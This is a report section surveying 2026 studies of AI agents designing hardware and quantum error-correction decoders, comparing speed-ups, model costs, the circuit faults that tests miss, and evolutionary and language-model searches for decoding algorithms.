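
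## September to November 2026: what other agents achieved in hardware and decoder design

By late 2026, agents often made unoptimised designs run tens of times faster, and one team reported model costs below $10 per run. IBM's 52-fold gain for $26 is therefore plausible. But agents mostly improved by a factor of only 1 to 3 on designs that experts or good compilers had already optimised. Showing that an agent's design is correct is also harder than showing that it is fast.

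### Speed-ups over unoptimised programs

HLSClaw (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026, *HLSCLAW*) closely resembles IBM's agent factory in that it also rewrites HLS programs and searches for pragmas. A language model reads the HLS tool's report, identifies the main bottleneck and looks up remedies in a library of technical documentation and more than 100 code templates. The model rewrites the program, and a search routine then tries up to 13 designs with different pragmas. If the result is still poor, the model restructures the program in another way.

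The researchers tested HLSClaw on twelve programs, including matrix multiplication, string search and a small neural network, and measured each speed-up against the original program. They also ran two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and ScaleHLS, a conventional compiler that uses no language model. The table gives geometric means.

| System | Speed-up in clock cycles | Speed-up in running time |
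|---|---|---|
| HLSClaw | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Codex | 23.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Code | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| ScaleHLS | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Running time also depends on the clock period each design achieved. Four of the coding agents' designs missed the 5-nanosecond target by a wide margin, and when clock period is included, both agents do worse than the conventional compiler on running time.

One program shows that a circuit can use fewer cycles and still take longer to run. Its pragma specified that a new loop step should start every cycle, although each addition needed the result of the previous one. The circuit took 1,990 cycles, but its clock period grew to 9.35 nanoseconds, for a runtime of 18.6 microseconds. HLSClaw split the running total into four partial sums, which raised the count to 3,506 cycles but shortened the clock period to 3.19 nanoseconds, reducing the runtime to 11.2 microseconds. The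 clock periods are estimates because they come from synthesis reports rather than routed designs.

The speedup also required much more hardware. On a weighted score of logic units, memory blocks and multipliers, HLSClaw's designs were about 15 times larger than the originals, so speed per unit of hardware only doubled. A decoder has less room to grow because IBM's Relay-BP circuit already fills half of a very large FPGA.

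For four of the programs, Ge and colleagues measured how much of the gain in cycles came from pragmas and how much from rewriting.

| Program | Pragmas only | Rewriting only | Both, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| String search | 10.7 | 6.1 | 63.6 |
| Vector normalisation | 1.5 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Neural network | 4.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Matrix–vector products | 26.6 | 34.3 | 63.0 |

IBM's March study could not separate these effects as clearly, because its automatic baseline searched only a narrow set of pragmas. Here, searching for pragmas alone achieved between a tenth and a half of the final speed-up, and the rest depended on the model restructuring the code.

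### Smaller gains over optimised designs

Ding and colleagues also tested their agents on programs that were already well optimised. For three tasks, a specialised compiler produced an HLS program, and two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol, then tried to improve it. The results ranged from no improvement to a 3.3-fold gain.

The largest gain came on a convolution, a calculation that slides a small window across an image. The compiler's program stored arrays totalling about 405,000 numbers. An agent rewrote it to keep only two rows and a small window, or 1,842 numbers. This cut the number of cycles by 61%, from 539,726 to 209,297, and the number of memory blocks from 224 to 2. The agent then edited the RTL that the HLS tool had generated. Two multipliers each had a constant input, so the agent replaced them with lookup tables. The clock period fell by 9%, from 4.20 to 3.82 nanoseconds,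 and the number of cycles stayed the same.

On matrix multiplication, both models made the design 20% to 30% faster, almost entirely by raising the clock speed. The cycle count changed by less than 2%. Neither model improved the remaining design, whose simulation took so long that the agents had little time to try alternatives.

These results are better supported than HLSClaw's because Ding and colleagues simulated the finished circuits and took the clock period from the routed designs. However, they ran each experiment only once.

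In their comparison of the two models on six tasks, the weaker model achieved 40% of the stronger one's speed-up when it wrote RTL, but 95% when it used HLS. If the same holds for decoders, a cheap model could have been enough for IBM's result.

### What a search costs

The model costs of $8.12 and $6.70 in *SparseCraft* each covered one Claude Opus 5.5 run of 15 full evaluations. An iteration took about 21 minutes, so a run needed roughly five hours of computing. In each evaluation, the system built the accelerator, simulated it cycle by cycle, compared every output bit for bit with the correct result and synthesised the circuit to estimate its area and check its clock. The researchers also planted ten faults in working designs, and a repair agent fixed all of them at the first attempt for $1.98 in total.

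The headline gains are less impressive than they look, because the score multiplies three improvements together. In the $8.12 run, the best design used 17 times less energy than the standard configuration, ran 4.9 times faster and took up about half the area, which multiplies to a 159-fold gain. A random search with the same number of evaluations reached a 65-fold gain, so the agent's result was about 2.5 times better. The agent's prompts also contained useful hints, such as that a smaller memory would help.

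The designs worked well only on the workload for which the agent had optimised them. The researchers tried the designs for a sparse neural network on part of a language model. There, those designs were only 1.2 times as energy-efficient as the standard configuration, while an expert's configuration was 3.4 times as efficient. A decoder circuit that agents tune to one code and one noise level could lose its advantage in the same way.

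### Why speed-ups with different baselines cannot be ranked

Suppose a naive program takes 100 microseconds and an expert's version takes 2. One agent starts from the naive program and matches the expert, a 50-fold gain. Another starts from the expert's version and gets it down to 1 microsecond, which is only a 2-fold gain but makes its design twice as fast as the first agent's.

The same designs can therefore produce very different figures.

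| Result | Gain over the unoptimised design | Gain over the strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| HLSClaw, running time | 30.6 | 1.7 (conventional compiler) |
| *SparseCraft*, energy × time × area | 164 | 2.1 (expert) |
| *SparseCraft*, clock cycles | 5.5 | 1.04 (expert) |

The last two rows differ because they measure different things. The designs by *SparseCraft*'s agents were hardly faster than the expert's and improved mostly on energy and area.

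A geometric mean can also overstate the gain in total running time. If an agent makes one program 100 times faster and leaves another unchanged, the geometric mean is 10. But if each program originally took an hour, the pair now takes just over one hour instead of two, so the overall speedup is about 2. HLSClaw's geometric mean is 30.6, while two harmonic means, which reflect total running time in this way, are 7.5 and 5.7.

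IBM's 52-fold cut cannot be ranked against HLSClaw's 39-fold gain or *SparseCraft*'s 164-fold gain without a comparison on the same program, chip, area limit and measure of speed.

### Circuits that pass the design tools but compute the wrong thing

Design tools check whether a circuit can be built, so a circuit can pass their checks and still give wrong answers. The clearest figures on this problem come from *FinHardBench* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), which tested six language models on writing circuits for 33 financial trading tasks. Of 594 attempts, 206 (35%) produced a circuit that the tools could place and route but that failed a functional test, and 212 produced one that routed and passed.

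One task was to compute the relative strength index, which rates recent price movements from 0 to 100. Ten of the models' circuits reached the end of the design process, but nine were wrong. Several always returned 100, which passed the tests that accepted any value from 70 to 100. The tools issued no warning, and the reports on speed and area looked plausible.

Even correct circuits could be slow. To calculate an average price, the models usually wrote a single division of two 48-bit numbers, which the tool turned into a chain of more than 100 logic levels. The slowest path in the circuits that passed took 13.7 times as long as in the reference design, which computes one bit of the quotient per clock cycle.

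The 35% figure probably overstates the risk for a system like IBM's. Each model made three separate attempts at each circuit without feedback, and several of the models were weaker than the best available at the time. In a small follow-up, coding agents that could test and revise their work solved two of the hard tasks, including the relative strength index.

Agents that can run tests still write faulty code along the way. In one of Ge and colleagues' experiments, 3 of 16 rewritten programs gave wrong results. The system caught them by running each new version and the original on the same eight sets of random inputs. This also saved time, because the slow HLS tool never processed the faulty versions.

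### From simulation to live hardware

The development of an encryption card gives an idea of how much work lies between a promising design and a working one. In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how one developer built the card with Claude Code between January and June 2026. (They are a different team from the one behind the *CHEQ* decoder tests.) The card's FPGA runs two standard methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers, one for exchanging keys and one for signing messages.

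The project's logs cover 232 tasks, of which 72% succeeded, counting those that needed several attempts or human corrections. The success rate was 85% for documentation, 53% for synthesis and optimisation, and 50% for integrating the design and getting it to work on the board. The developer made corrections in about half of the tasks for which the logs recorded this information.

The researchers attribute the difference to what the model can observe. It can read code and tool reports but can't see leftover data in a communication channel or a register that failed to reset. Some circuits passed simulation and then failed on the board because two parts exchanged signals at slightly the wrong moment. Three apparent circuit faults turned out to be errors in the host computer's software. The first builds with a working high-speed link to the host date from 4 May, and all six cryptographic operations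 first gave exactly the right output on 28 May.

The standard tests missed one fault. To sign a message, the circuit generates a candidate signature, checks that certain numbers are small enough, and tries again if they are not. Because of a delay in reading the memory, the check finished before the last one or two numbers arrived. The circuit still passed every test with published answers and an early run of about 84,000 checks. A later randomised run found a message whose fifth candidate was invalid only in the part the circuit had not checked. After the repair, the card passed 779,945 checks in eight hours.

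A belief-propagation decoder could hide a similar fault, since it too repeats a calculation until it finds an acceptable answer.

### Faults that tests and reviews miss

The same team then moved the design to a larger FPGA with a clock three times as fast. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six operations again gave exactly the right output on the card. Its interface could handle 85 of the 285 official test cases, and the card passed all 85. The operator spent at least 19 hours on the project over 15 weeks, not counting time waiting for the agents.

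The researchers used this project to measure how many faults the agents' tests would miss. They made 399 altered copies of three parts of the circuit, each with one random change, and ran the tests on every copy. The tests caught 303, or 76%. Some changes have no effect on what a circuit does, and excluding those puts the detection rate between 80% and 93%.

The surviving copies revealed gaps in the tests. For example, none of the tests for one part covered its response to an invalid encrypted message. An agent wrote five new tests in under two hours, and on a fresh set of altered copies they raised the detection rate for that part from 48% to 74%. The original design passed all five, so they revealed no error in it. Engineers could use the same method to check whether a decoder's tests are demanding enough.

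Tests with known answers also can't show whether a circuit rejects malformed input or keeps a secret key from leaking. The original card had four flaws of these kinds. The researchers asked new sessions of a review agent to look for them, and then for other flaws that a program had planted in the newer design.

| What the agent had to find | What it reviewed | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | The relevant part | 54 of 54 |
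| Missing format checks on signatures | The whole design | 3 of 6 |
| Missing range checks on signatures | The whole design | 1 of 6 |
| Planted flaws in signature checking | The relevant part | 20 of 20 |
| Planted flaws in key protection | The relevant part | 3 of 20 |

(The two whole-design rows are for a plain request to review the code. A prompt with more detailed guidance led to both flaws in all six sessions.)

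Formal checks, which use mathematical proof to cover every possible input, exposed all of the planted key-protection flaws, although the researchers had to add one of the checks for this experiment. Such a check might also prove that a decoder returns an answer within a fixed number of cycles for every syndrome, but it would not show that the answer is good.

### Searching for a better decoding algorithm

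Redesigning a circuit is meant to produce the decoder's answers sooner while keeping them the same or nearly the same. Researchers can also search for a different algorithm, but this changes the answers, so they have to compare logical error rates as well as speed.

Dueñez, Hernandez Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Decoding Algorithms for Quantum Error Correction*, broke published decoders into 38 basic operations and used an evolutionary search to recombine them. The search keeps the most promising programs, alters or combines them at random, and repeats this for 80 generations. It uses no language model. They targeted a smaller code related to the Gross code, with 12 logical qubits in 72 data qubits, at a physical error rate of 0.4%.

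The reference decoder is a fast version of BP+OSD that carries over part of the previous iteration's estimates, a technique called damping. It makes a logical error in about 5.5% of trials and takes 8.8 milliseconds per trial on one processor core. Before the search began, the researchers set three criteria for success.

| Bar | Requirement | Decoders that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | No published decoder in the comparison beats it on both speed and accuracy, and it beats at least one on both | 13 by estimated work, 12 by measured time |
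| Stretch | More accurate than the reference, at a cost at least 1.4 times lower | 4 |
| Reach | As accurate as BP+OSD with a combination sweep, at the same low cost | 0 |

The best-performing fast decoder, C03, made 23% fewer errors than the reference and took 64% as long. It is largely a new tuning of a published method that sorts possible errors into clusters, but it uses min-sum instead of the exact probability formulas. The searches that started from random code rediscovered BP+OSD. Like IBM's agents in March, the evolutionary search mostly found better ways to use known techniques.

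This study also contains a large speed-up that did not come from the search. The damped reference is 103 times faster than the standard software package for BP+OSD. Part of that gain comes from a more efficient program. When Dueñez and colleagues ran both versions in the same software, the gain was 41-fold. This smaller gain came from simpler formulas, a different order of calculation, damping and a limit of 10 iterations instead of 30. The logical error rate rose from 4.4% to 5.5%.

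Researchers have also used language models in this kind of search. In *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026), a model supplied the initial programs and occasional changes. The best resulting decoder, E083, was more accurate than C03 but slower. In five matched comparisons, searches with the model always beat those that began with random code but never beat those that began with experts' decoders. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with a language model. In one run it used the same 38 operations, and in another it could write any Python code.

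| Decoder | Logical errors | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| C03 | 4.2% | 5.7 milliseconds |
| E083 | 3.2% | 36 milliseconds |
| AlphaEvolve, 38 operations | 4.3% | 53 milliseconds |
| AlphaEvolve, free Python | 1.95% | 168 milliseconds |
| Relay-BP, 5 solutions | 3.2% | 190 milliseconds |
| Relay-BP, 9 solutions | 2.8% | 271 milliseconds |

(The figures come from two sets of 200,000 simulated trials, so small differences in accuracy mean little.)

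In software, AlphaEvolve's free Python decoder was faster and more accurate than Relay-BP. The AlphaEvolve run that used the 38 operations took 5,144 programs and 167 million tokens, nearly 30 times as many tokens as the median run in IBM's March study.

All these times are for software, and the order could change on an FPGA. Relay-BP is slow on a single processor core, but its many small calculations can run at the same time in a circuit. C03 solves equations by elimination, the kind of step that makes OSD hard to build in hardware, and AlphaEvolve's Python program also solves equations. None of the searches rewarded a decoder for being easy to turn into a circuit.
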